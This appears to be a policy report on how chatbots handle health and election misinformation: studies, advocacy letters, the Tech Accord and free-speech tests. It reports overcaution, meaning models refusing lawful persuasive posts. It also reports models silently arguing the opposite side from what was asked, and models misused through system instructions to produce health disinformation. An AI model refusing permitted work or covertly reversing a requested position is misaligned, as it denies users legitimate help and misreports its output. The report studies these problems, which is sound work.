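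Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that the high-risk rate rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Users may have brought harder problems to the newer models or had longer conversations with them. The donated histories end in February 2026, before OpenAI released the models for which it reported improvements in June, so the two sets of findings do not conflict.

Web search is less dependable for health than for elections because clinics have a reason to exaggerate what their treatments can do, while a county clerk has no reason to publish a false election deadline. In November 2026, researchers at a Canadian university asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, which some private clinics offer to treat with stem cells. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private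 providers, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026).

Users can also introduce errors. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York gave chatbots fictional patient cases containing made-up medical terms, and the chatbots often described the nonexistent conditions in detail. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes one of the researchers as warning that "a single misleading phrase" can produce a confident but entirely wrong answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the information might be inaccurate reduced the errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*. This safeguard is attractive because it is easy to add and does not block anyone's question.

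### Requests for false health claims

Some users want chatbots to give false health information. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025), Modi, Menz and colleagues configured five models as health disinformation chatbots. Four gave false answers every time and the fifth, Claude, did so 40% of the time, according to The Daily Star's *Can AI chatbots easily be misused to spread credible health misinformation?*.

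A follow-up in November 2025 tested newer models through the public chatbots. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, 2026) reports how often each chatbot produced false claims, such as that vaccines cause autism or that an alkaline diet cures cancer.

| Chatbot | Direct requests | Indirect requests |
|---|---:|---:|
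| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |

Gemini's safeguards seem to have depended almost entirely on how the user phrased the request. In a test with only direct requests, it would have looked as safe as Claude.

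Microsoft's Copilot runs on OpenAI's models, and the version tested was closely related to the one in ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused or corrected every false claim, while Copilot produced 60 in 90 attempts. The most likely explanation is that the safeguards around a model matter a great deal, and that a company does not automatically get them when it licenses the model. Copilot had also become worse since a similar test in 2023, when it rejected every direct request.

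All 90 requests sought disinformation, so a chatbot that refused to discuss vaccines at all would have had a perfect score. The study therefore does not measure how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users, such as a novelist who needs a convincing quack or a nurse preparing a talk on common myths. The scoring did leave these users some room by accepting answers that included a correction or a clear disclaimer. The six subjects were also easy cases in one respect, because the scientific evidence on them is clear.

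### The origin of COVID-19

In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It stopped three months later, after President Biden ordered an intelligence review and more scientists called for a proper investigation. Many people had also treated the idea of an accidental leak as a conspiracy theory, although a natural virus can escape from a laboratory as easily as an engineered one.

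The origin of COVID-19 is still uncertain. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. The FBI and the Department of Energy already leaned that way, while four other intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural transmission from animals. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a leak without records that China had not provided. By then the White House had put up a web page presenting the leak as the true origin.

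If a user asks whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, a chatbot can answer accurately even though nobody knows. It can explain that many of the earliest known cases clustered around a market that sold live animals, that a major coronavirus research centre is in the same city, and that investigators have found neither an infected animal from the market nor proof that the centre held the virus. It can also report who favours each explanation and how confident they are. Calling the leak either debunked or proven would mislead the user, and refusing to answer would keep the user from learning what is known.

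Now suppose the user wants a post arguing that the virus leaked. A persuasive post plays down the evidence about the market, so Claude might have to decline under a strict interpretation of Anthropic's ban on misleading claims. Declining would be a mistake, because readers of an opinion piece know they are getting one side, and the same interpretation would prohibit most opinion writing about science.

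The model should still get the facts right. It can cite the CIA's judgment, but it should not present that low-confidence judgment as proof or invent a leaked memo. It can also tell the user, outside the post, about the best opposing evidence. A post that accuses a named researcher of releasing the virus is different because it could ruin an innocent person's life. A post that presents the virus as a Chinese weapon is also different because the American intelligence agencies jointly rejected that claim.

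The Article 19 test supports the same conclusion. Protecting public health is a legitimate reason to limit speech, but believing in a laboratory leak will not change how a reader treats an infection, whereas a post claiming that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 could lead someone to take the wrong drug. Developers can check for consistency by also asking the model for a post in favour of the market explanation. If it writes that post but declines the one about a laboratory leak, its responses favour one side of an open dispute.

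### When health authorities disagree

For years the CDC and the main medical societies mostly agreed on vaccines, so a simple rule of following the CDC would have worked well enough for vaccine questions. But in May 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. The American Academy of Pediatrics responded that summer with its own schedule, which recommended the vaccine for all children aged 6 to 23 months.

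In November 2025, the CDC changed its web page on autism. Goodman (2025) reported in *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* that the new text called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out a link. A health department spokesman said health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that Sean O'Leary of the American Academy of Pediatrics wondered whether people could still trust the CDC.

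The CDC had recommended vaccinating every child against 17 diseases, and in January 2026 it cut that number to 11. KFF reported that a federal judge later put the recent changes to the vaccine schedule on hold and suspended the appointments of thirteen members of the CDC's vaccine committee. *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* (Brown, 2026) reports that by July some paediatricians were sending parents to websites other than the CDC's, including their own practices' sites.

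A chatbot should handle these disagreements according to what the user wants to know. If a mother asks what the CDC recommends, the chatbot should tell her, even if most doctors disagree, and include the date of the recommendation and any court order affecting it. She may need the official schedule because it can affect her insurance.

If she asks whether vaccines cause autism, the chatbot should answer from the evidence. Large studies in several countries have looked for a link and found none, and the CDC changed its page without any new study overturning them. No study can rule out a tiny effect, so under the CDC's new standard nobody could say that bread does not cause autism either. A chatbot that automatically followed the agency would have changed its answer overnight because officials decided to change the page.

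If she asks whether her healthy two-year-old should get a COVID-19 vaccine, there is more room for disagreement. Serious illness is rare at that age, and other wealthy countries have made different choices. The chatbot can explain what each body recommends and why, ask about conditions that would raise the child's risk, and suggest questions for the doctor. The medical societies can be wrong, but their view deserves considerable weight here because they publish their reasons and their members treat the patients.

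This makes redirects less reliable than they are for elections. A link to the CDC's autism page now takes parents to text that most experts consider false. NOTUS's *CDC Quietly Turned Off Vaccine Search Tool* reports that Vaccines.gov, a federal site for finding vaccines, had also stopped working properly, and that the CDC would not give a date for its return. The government's own chatbot is not a safe substitute. In September, Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. It got some right and some wrong.

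Parents are also divided or unsure. According to KFF, fewer than half of American adults trust federal agencies to make recommendations about childhood vaccines. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) reports that 63% of adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, and that most people were uncertain about it. A clear explanation of the evidence could help them more than a link to the developer's preferred agency.

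### The cost of refusing

Refusing to answer a health question can cause harm that the developer can't see, so a refusal can look cautious when it isn't. Suppose a woman asks late on a Saturday night whether emergency contraception can still work four days after sex. The common over-the-counter pill is labelled for use within three days, but a prescription pill, ulipristal, is approved for up to five. She can look for an online doctor that night if the chatbot tells her this, but if it refuses and tells her to call a clinic on Monday, she will be too late for either pill.

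Questions about drug safety can be just as urgent. A man with flu may ask whether he can take two cold remedies together when both contain acetaminophen, which damages the liver at high doses. If a model refuses to discuss doses, he has to guess. Refusals do the most harm to people who have nobody else to ask. KFF found that younger and poorer users were more likely to turn to AI because care was hard to get or afford.

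*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) compared the potential harm of following a model's medical advice with that of doing nothing, which is close to getting no answer. Experts rated thousands of possible actions in 100 cases where a family doctor or other generalist had asked a specialist for advice. Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

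For a rough comparison using these figures, suppose that after a refusal some patients reach a doctor who makes no mistakes, and the rest do nothing. Refusing would then be safer than the worst model if more than about a third of patients reached the doctor in time, and safer than the best model only if more than nine in ten did. The comparison also assumes that patients who get an answer follow it and never see a doctor, which overstates the risk of answering. The cases were harder than most questions people type at home, so the percentages do not apply directly to everyday use.

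More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest an important test. A developer that makes its model vaguer to avoid false statements may therefore make it more dangerous. Wu and colleagues also found that clinical tools that search medical literature and guidelines made fewer severe errors than general models, which is a good argument for giving models better sources.

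Wrong answers can still be very harmful. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's dedicated health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Someone with chest pain who hears that it can wait until Monday may be worse off than someone who gets a refusal and calls an ambulance. In a possible emergency, the chatbot should first tell the user plainly to get help and leave any explanation for afterward.

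For less urgent problems, a chatbot can help people make better use of a doctor. Google invited 5,960 American adults to take part in an experiment comparing an ordinary chatbot with two versions designed to prepare people for medical appointments. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), clinicians rated the conversations with the specialised versions as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and users more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Users answered the survey straight after the conversation, so the results do not show whether the appointments went better.

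### Can a chatbot correct a false belief?

The most encouraging experiment covered conspiracy theories in general, including some about COVID-19. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. Participants then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which either argued against the theory or discussed something unrelated. Arguing against the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

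Results for vaccines are less impressive. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* describes a University of Pennsylvania experiment with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neil Sehgal and colleagues recruited 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Some parents talked to a chatbot for three minutes, some read official health material and some got no message. Talking to a chatbot raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no message, but did no better than the official material. After 15 days the chatbots' effect had faded, while the official material's effect had lasted.

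The two studies measured different things, since a parent can accept that a vaccine is safe and still put off the appointment. Costello's participants also told the model what they believed and why, so it could respond to their specific reasons. An official leaflet cannot do that, but it may already contain the right answers to common worries about HPV.

Conversation may be most useful against material that is accurate but misleading. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) cites research in which vaccine-sceptical posts without factual errors increased scepticism 46 times as much as posts that fact-checkers had flagged. For example, a headline may truthfully report that a doctor died two weeks after a vaccination. A chatbot can explain that when millions of people get a vaccine, some will die soon afterwards of unrelated causes, and can describe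 how investigators look for a real connection.

Outside experiments, people who often use chatbots for health advice are more likely to believe vaccine myths. AInauten's *Frequent AI chatbot users more likely to believe anti-vaccine myths, poll finds* reports that this held in a KFF poll of 2,480 adults even after accounting for age, education, race and party. The chatbots may be spreading the myths, or people who already distrust doctors may be turning to chatbots. In the experiments, researchers told the model which belief to challenge and paid people to take part, whereas a parent at home who distrusts doctors chooses the question and can end the chat if the answer is unwelcome.

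## What have civil-rights groups and other advocates asked for?

Many civil-rights and voting-rights groups want chatbots to stop answering questions about how to vote and to send people to election officials instead, because the state itself sets voting rules such as deadlines. Sending users to an official source works badly when experts dispute what the source says, as they now dispute the CDC's page on autism.

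The groups made this demand in a letter to technology executives on June 17, 2026. Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026) reproduces the letter in full. The 24 signers include the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the NAACP, the Legal Defense Fund, the Latino civil-rights organisation LULAC, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 groups.

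### What the 2026 letter demands

The strongest of the letter's six demands is that chatbots should not answer questions about when, where and how to vote, who is eligible, or how to register. The groups say chatbots should instead redirect users to an election office's website or a trusted nonpartisan source, such as the Election Protection Hotline, which the Lawyers' Committee runs.

The groups want the same restrictions for "any inquiries about elections or political candidates". Taken literally, this would prevent a chatbot from explaining what a primary is or how a senator voted on a farm bill. In their letter, they ask that the chatbot at least disclose how accurate its answers are and urge users to check them with a trusted source. It is unclear whether this minimum would satisfy the groups for every election question or only for the wider set about candidates and politics. This matters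 because several companies already come close to the minimum, but none of the main companies accepts the full demand.

The same section asks developers to restrict the use of their tools for targeted campaigning and political advertisements, or at least require labels. It also asks social media platforms to bring back professional fact-checkers, keep people in charge of automated moderation, and take extra precautions from 90 days before the election until officials certify the results.

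The groups want generators to attach durable provenance marks, such as watermarks and C2PA data, and platforms to use those marks to label both human-made and AI-made content. Labelling human-made content goes beyond what most platforms do, and it would favour photographers whose cameras can sign their pictures.

The groups also want an easy way to report false election information, with published rules on how the company will respond. They ask for reports before and after the November election that break down the number of problems by rule, by language and by how the company found them. The reports would also include the number of voting questions users asked and the most common ones. This is probably the easiest demand to defend, because it stops nobody from writing or reading anything, and outsiders otherwise have little way to learn what chatbots tell voters in private.

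The remaining demands are for developers to ban cyberattacks and help election offices defend themselves, and for companies to renew the Tech Accord, a set of promises many of them made before the 2024 elections.

### The groups' reasons

The letter came after a recent Supreme Court ruling on the Voting Rights Act and the redrawing of many districts had left people unsure where and how to vote. A model trained on older text is most likely to be wrong where the rules have just changed.

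The groups are also concerned about voter suppression, which is much older than chatbots. In *Statement of Maya Wiley*, Wiley (2023), who heads the Leadership Conference, reminded a Senate committee that states undermined the Black vote for a hundred years before the Voting Rights Act of 1965. She said that after the Supreme Court weakened the act in 2013, states and counties again put up barriers for Black, Latino and Native voters, among others. A chatbot's mistake is more likely to keep someone from voting if they already have to deal with a new identification rule and a different polling place.

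People have also deliberately aimed falsehoods at these voters. *Overcoming Racial Harms to Democracy from Artificial Intelligence* (Overton, 2025) describes a Facebook page called Williams & Kalvin that was presented as the work of two Black men from Atlanta but belonged to Russia's Internet Research Agency. On Election Day in 2016, the page ran an advertisement telling Black users to boycott the election. Black audiences accounted for half of the clicks on the agency's advertisements, though Black Americans were only about 13% of the population.

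In the 2020 campaign, American political operatives sent robocalls to 85,000 people in largely Black areas. On the calls, a woman who said she worked for a civil-rights organisation falsely warned that the police would use the details of people who voted by mail to find those with outstanding warrants, and that credit card companies would use them to collect debts. Overton reports that YouTube advertisements targeting Spanish speakers falsely claimed that Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro supported Joe Biden, and got more than 100,000 views in Florida in nine days. For 2024, the letter cites a robocall that imitated Biden's voice and a video of supposed Haitian voters that American officials attributed to Russia.

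Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that AI makes such deception cheaper and harder to spot. Someone who wanted to pose as members of a Spanish-speaking community once had to hire a Spanish speaker, who might expose the scheme. Now one person with little money can produce fluent messages, cloned voices and hundreds of versions for different audiences. Overton adds that AI can do harm unintentionally. Models learn from text in which some communities appear rarely or unfairly, and they tend to reproduce the dominant pattern, so they may serve those communities worse.

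This history is a good reason to mark fake recordings and act quickly against people who deceive voters. It supports the redirect demand less directly, because the 2016 advertisement and the 2020 robocalls did not need generative AI, and a chatbot that refused to discuss registration deadlines would not have stopped either. Overton calls the technology more "an evolution than a revolution" in disinformation. He also expects AI to help underfunded community groups and candidates of colour, who could lose some of that help if every developer adopted the letter's limits on campaign material.

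One of the groups' predictions has not held up well so far. Wiley warned in 2023 that models had absorbed so many old election falsehoods that they could become a "time bomb". When de la Fuente and colleagues put familiar falsehoods to six chatbots in June 2026, the chatbots rejected 91% of them in English. The letter's evidence on wrong answers is also old, since it cites the Associated Press's report on the early 2024 test in which chatbots got about half of voters' questions wrong. The letter supports its statement that chatbots use falsehoods to persuade voters with an article on experiments in which researchers had told the chatbots to be persuasive.

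### How the demands developed

In April 2024 more than 200 organisations, researchers and journalists wrote to 12 social media platforms, according to Free Press' *More Than 200 Groups Urge Leading Tech Platforms to Implement Election-Integrity Policies* (2024). Free Press, a media-policy group, organised the letter. The privacy group EPIC (2024) lists its six requests:

- restore earlier election policies and hire enough staff to enforce them
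- act against deceptive political advertisements
- require disclosure of AI-made political content, prohibit political deepfakes and promote factual election information
- reduce the spread of election disinformation
- hold politicians and influencers to the same rules as everyone else
- let outsiders see how moderation works

Eight of the 12 platforms replied in writing. None accepted all six requests or gave a timetable, and only TikTok promised to hire more human reviewers, according to Free Press' *Civil-Society Leaders Assess Big Tech Election-Integrity Efforts in Momentous Election Year* (2024).

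A second, more specific letter went to nine social media executives in June 2024 and appears in the Leadership Conference's *Civil Society Organizations Demand Big Tech Protect Voters Against Disinformation* (2024). For example, it asked platforms to remove the share button from a post after four consecutive reshares, moderate posts in the most widely spoken languages in the United States, and amplify accurate information about when, where and how to vote.

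The 2026 letter uses the same phrase about time, place and manner, but it asks for a redirect that replaces the chatbot's own answer, whereas amplifying official information adds to what voters can read. Neither of the 2024 letters went to OpenAI or Anthropic, and both were mainly about posts.

Chatbots were more cautious in 2024. Gemini declined many election questions, and ChatGPT sent people to CanIVote.org. PBS carried a report that Anthropic was planning a new way to give users accurate voting information because it did not train its model often enough. So the groups are now asking companies to resume a practice they dropped as their models improved.

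In between, the groups mostly tried to stop platforms from dropping safeguards. More than 16,000 people signed a petition against Meta's decision to end professional fact-checking and loosen its rules, according to the Leadership Conference's *Industry Accountability*. In January 2026, in the Leadership Conference's *An Open Letter to Tech Companies*, Wiley urged executives across the industry not to give in to Trump administration pressure to abandon work against misinformation. She also asked them to employ human moderators directly, give a specific reason for each moderation decision, check AI systems for bias and disclose their training data.

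Wiley told the companies by letter that they have a legal right to decide what they publish. Free-speech groups often make the same argument when a government tries to dictate moderation. An advocacy group can ask a company to adopt stricter rules and tell it to resist officials who want looser ones without contradicting itself, because the company can ignore the group without fear of losing a federal contract. The January letter did not call for chatbots to stop answering voters.

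### The Tech Accord

Companies made their most detailed joint promises in the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. Twenty companies signed at first, and the conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* now lists 27, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X. xAI and DeepSeek are not listed.

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) contains eight commitments. Companies promised to develop ways of marking and identifying AI-made content, assess their models for election risks, and try to detect deceptive content on their platforms and respond to it. They also promised to share what they learned with one another, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and support public education.

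The accord defines deceptive content as convincing AI-made audio, video or images that misrepresent candidates or officials, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. This definition omits written text, so the accord doesn't cover a chatbot that types the wrong deadline. Renewing it unchanged would not address the errors that the redirect demand is meant to prevent. The accord also excludes models intended mainly for business customers, and its commitments ran only "through 2024".

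Under the accord, platforms that act against deceptive content must take care to protect educational, documentary, artistic, satirical and political expression. The 2026 letter has no such exception, although its signers would presumably accept the accord's.

Critics thought the promises were weak from the start. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center told reporters that the language was not as strong as one might have expected, according to an article carried by PBS. Free Press called them "empty promises" in the headline of *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord*. Public Citizen's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* welcomed the accord but called for companies to hold back risky tools, especially text-to-video generators, until they had adequate safeguards. That would have protected voters from some fakes, but it would also have kept the tools from every film-maker and teacher.

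A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined whether the companies had kept their commitments. It used three sets of company reports: replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, updates for the accord's website, and answers to the center's own questions. About 85% of the signers replied to Warner, but fewer than half submitted an update or answered the center. On average, the reports covered about two-thirds of the eight commitments.

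ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times. Some replies were detailed and others were vague. Google cited a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, while X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe any specific measures.

The review can't establish how well the safeguards worked. The center credited each company with its best answer from the three rounds, and the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that reviewers accepted the companies' claims as truthful. A company could look better than it was if it described its work well, or worse if it didn't reply. The center had signed the June 2024 letter, so it was not neutral. Its main criticism is still persuasive because the accord had no common measures or outside audit.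 The center proposed that signers of any future accord pay into a shared fund for independent auditors.

### Which demands have the companies met?

The table compares the 2026 letter with the companies' announcements and outside tests from this year.

| Demand | Met? | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made files | Partly | OpenAI and Google mark images; some of Meta's lacked C2PA data |
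| Label AI-made posts | Partly | Four platforms labelled 61% of test uploads in September |
| Redirect voting questions instead of answering | No | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer; Claude also shows a link |
| Point users to trusted sources | Unevenly | When asked about false claims, GPT-5.5 and Grok did so over 90% of the time, Muse Spark 42% |
| Restrict campaign material | Divided | OpenAI bans mass campaign messages; Anthropic allows honest campaigning |
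| Act on reports and violations | Partly | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can restrict accounts; election officials may not know whom to contact |
| Publish election figures | Partly | Anthropic released test scores and OpenAI described some abuse, without the breakdown the letter wants |
| Ban use for cyberattacks | Mostly | The letter says many developers already do |
| Renew the Tech Accord | Unclear | Its commitments ended in 2024, though some companies continue the work |

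The companies have done most on safeguards that leave the user's answer or picture intact, and have refused the demand that would make their chatbots less useful. Their refusal is partly self-interested, but users also lose something when a chatbot won't answer, so advocates need evidence that the change would leave voters better off.

### Would voters be better off with a redirect?

The figures from de la Fuente and colleagues make a rough test possible. In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary voting questions were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Count each complete answer as 1, each outdated or wrong answer as minus *k*, and everything else as 0. The average value of answering is then:

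0.71 − 0.12*k*

The number *k* measures how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good that a complete one does. If *k* is 3, one wrong answer cancels out three complete ones.

A redirect is worth *f*, the share of people who go on to find the correct answer. Redirecting is better than answering when *f* is greater than 0.71 − 0.12*k*. If wrong answers do no harm (*k* = 0), a redirect is better only if more than 71% of people find the correct answer. If *k* is 3, the threshold falls to 35%. If *k* is about 6, answering does as much harm as good, so a redirect that nobody followed would be no worse.

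Chatbots varied widely around the average. GPT-5.5 gave complete answers 89% of the time, so at most 11% of its answers were wrong. DeepSeek gave complete answers 63% of the time, and at least 20% of its answers were outdated. These figures set limits on each chatbot's break-even point.

| Harm of a wrong answer (*k*) | All six models | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 71% | 89% | 63% |
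| 1 | 59% | At least 78% | At most 43% |
| 3 | 35% | At least 56% | At most 3% |

If wrong answers are seriously harmful, DeepSeek should almost certainly redirect voters. For GPT-5.5, a redirect would be better than an answer only if it worked for most people. The letter's demand is therefore too broad to apply to every chatbot, but it could be a sensible default for any developer that cannot show its chatbot's answers are accurate.

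The case for redirecting is stronger in Spanish, where 55% of answers were complete and 18% were outdated or wrong. With *k* at 3, answering is worth only 0.01. But a redirect will help a Spanish speaker only if the official page is in Spanish.

### What the calculation leaves out

The result depends heavily on the 16% of English answers that were unclear or incomplete, which the formula counts as zero. Many of these would still have helped. If each were worth half a complete answer, the break-even point with *k* at 3 would rise from 35% to 43%. But some left out a required step, which could lead to a rejected ballot. If every unclear or incomplete answer did as much harm as a wrong one, answering would be worth −0.13, and redirecting would always be better.

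Wrong answers also vary widely in how much harm they do. In the October test by Innovating for the Public Good, fewer than half of the outdated or wrong answers could have led a voter to make a mistake, so the average *k* may be much lower than the worst cases suggest. The June figures also probably overstate the errors a typical voter sees now.

The formula overstates how well redirects work, too. It assumes that everyone who finds the official page gets the right answer there, but some election websites still have old deadlines and outdated PDFs. It also assumes that people who don't find the answer are no worse off, but some of them will ask a friend or a less reliable chatbot and get a false answer.

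### How many people would find the answer?

Nobody seems to have measured *f* directly for chatbot users. OpenAI reported that about a million ChatGPT responses sent people to CanIVote.org in the month before the 2024 election, but didn't report how many people clicked the link or found what they needed. Most adults in AP-NORC's poll before the midterms thought it was easy to find out how to register, but that is only an opinion about one fairly simple task, and people who turn to a chatbot may be the ones who find official websites difficult.

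In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the searches of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary, which pairs an answer with links, people clicked one of those links about 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Someone who needs a registration deadline and gets no answer has a better reason to click than the average searcher, so these figures are weak evidence about *f*. But they do suggest that the letter's minimum, a reminder to check a trusted source, would protect few people from a wrong answer.

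A company could measure *f* fairly easily by giving some users an answer and others a redirect, then asking all of them the next day what the deadline was. The advocacy groups could also add click rates to the figures they want companies to publish. Without this evidence, they are asking companies to give up answers that are usually right in exchange for a benefit nobody has measured.

A narrower policy would avoid much of this uncertainty. A chatbot could answer when it has found the current rule on an official site and redirect the user when it hasn't. Only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, so redirecting those users would be better if more than a third of them then found the answer, even if wrong answers did no harm. This policy would preserve most of the good answers and focus caution on the states and counties where the rules have just changed.

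De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that developers make chatbots express uncertainty when a rule is new or depends on the voter's circumstances, and check that answers in other languages are as complete as those in English. They also ask election offices to remove old pages that cause chatbots to give wrong answers. They are concerned that partnerships with voting-information services concentrate on big national elections, which leaves voters in primaries and local races with less help. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Max Read, one of the researchers, said that developers present chatbots as more complete and accessible than searching for yourself.

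### Questions about candidates

Extending the redirect to questions about candidates is much harder to justify. Pew found that about three-quarters of people who used chatbots for election information were looking for candidates' positions. Election offices can tell a voter who is running, but they don't usually explain what a water board candidate thinks about rates. Nonpartisan voter guides explain candidates' positions well for prominent races, but often poorly or not at all for small ones.

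A redirect would also stop chatbots from correcting falsehoods, which they do fairly well when the claim is familiar. A man who asks whether voting machines switched millions of votes in 2020 would get a link to his county clerk instead of an explanation of how officials checked the results. He might reasonably conclude that the chatbot was avoiding the question.

The groups have a better case for the simple question "Who is on my ballot?" Election offices publish official sample ballots, and chatbots answered this question badly when The Washington Post tested them. A link to the sample ballot would serve the voter better than the chatbot's own answer, and the chatbot could still discuss the candidates once the voter knew who they were.

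## How much lawful speech do the safeguards block?

Sending every voter's question to an election office would increase refusals, and free-speech groups think chatbots already refuse too much. Tests from 2025 and 2026 partly support them. Most leading models will explain almost any lawful view, but several often decline to write a persuasive post or a protest flyer that takes a side. The tests overstate how much the misinformation rules alone would block, because they also count refusals caused by hate speech rules or a general avoidance of politics.

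### Arguments and Facebook posts

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave eight models the same 64 prompts between August 26 and September 10, 2025. The prompts were all lawful, and most concerned current political disputes, such as whether the United States owes reparations for racism, whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments, and who is to blame for the war in Ukraine. In 24 prompts the researchers asked for the arguments behind a view, and in 40 they asked for a Facebook post promoting one. They counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or argued against the requested view. They counted a post that took the requested side as accepted, even if it added counterarguments.

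| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All 64 prompts | Developer's result in 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
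| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

The six American and French models explained every view the researchers asked them to, but refused 42 of the 240 requests for posts, or about 18%. Claude and GPT-5 accounted for 30 of those refusals. The two Chinese models declined to explain some views, always on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre.

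Models were much more restrictive a year and a half earlier. In February 2024, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) tested six chatbots, which refused more than 40% of the prompts and would generally write for one side of a question but not the other. Claude wrote none of the requested Facebook posts. The researchers later added prompts, so the results from the two years are not strictly comparable, but the new prompts are unlikely to explain a rise as large as Claude's, from 0% to 58%.

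The 2025 figures are less precise than they look. The team chose the subjects by consensus, tried each prompt once and used only English. A single post changes a figure by 2.5 percentage points. Some of Claude's refusals may also have followed Anthropic's ban on campaign content, which the company dropped in the month the test ended.

A perfect score may not be the right goal. In Modi's health tests two months later, Grok 4 and Llama 4 wrote most of the false claims requested, while slightly newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude wrote none. So, of the five American models, the two most reluctant to write lawful posts came from the developers whose chatbots best resisted writing dangerous false claims. Five developers are too few to prove that one tendency causes the other. But a model that accepts every request doesn't show the judgment that free-speech groups say they want, and a test made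 up only of acceptable requests can't detect this.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also ranked the models' "free-speech culture", using 27 questions on topics including company policies, openness and the results above. Grok 4 came first with 65% of the available points. Its developer, xAI, scored well on written rules partly because it had few of them.

### When the post argues the other side

A model can also block speech without refusing. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton looked for this in a companion chapter published by The Future of Free Speech (2025). They took 50 headlines from 30 American news sources across the political spectrum and had AI models turn them into 264 questions, such as whether Congress should preserve $1.1 billion for public broadcasting. For each question, they asked four models for a yes answer, a no answer, a social media post arguing yes and one arguing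 no.

No model refused a request, but some models sometimes argued the opposite of what the researchers asked for. When asked for a post arguing no, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 each argued yes 22% of the time. When asked for a post arguing yes, they argued no 11% and 13% of the time, respectively. Gemini and Grok rarely reversed the position, and GPT-4o rarely did so when giving a plain answer instead of a post.

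Greene and Shapiro call this soft moderation and point out that the models didn't tell the user about the switch. Someone who asks for one post will probably notice that it argues for the wrong side, but a campaign volunteer who generates 200 and skims them may not.

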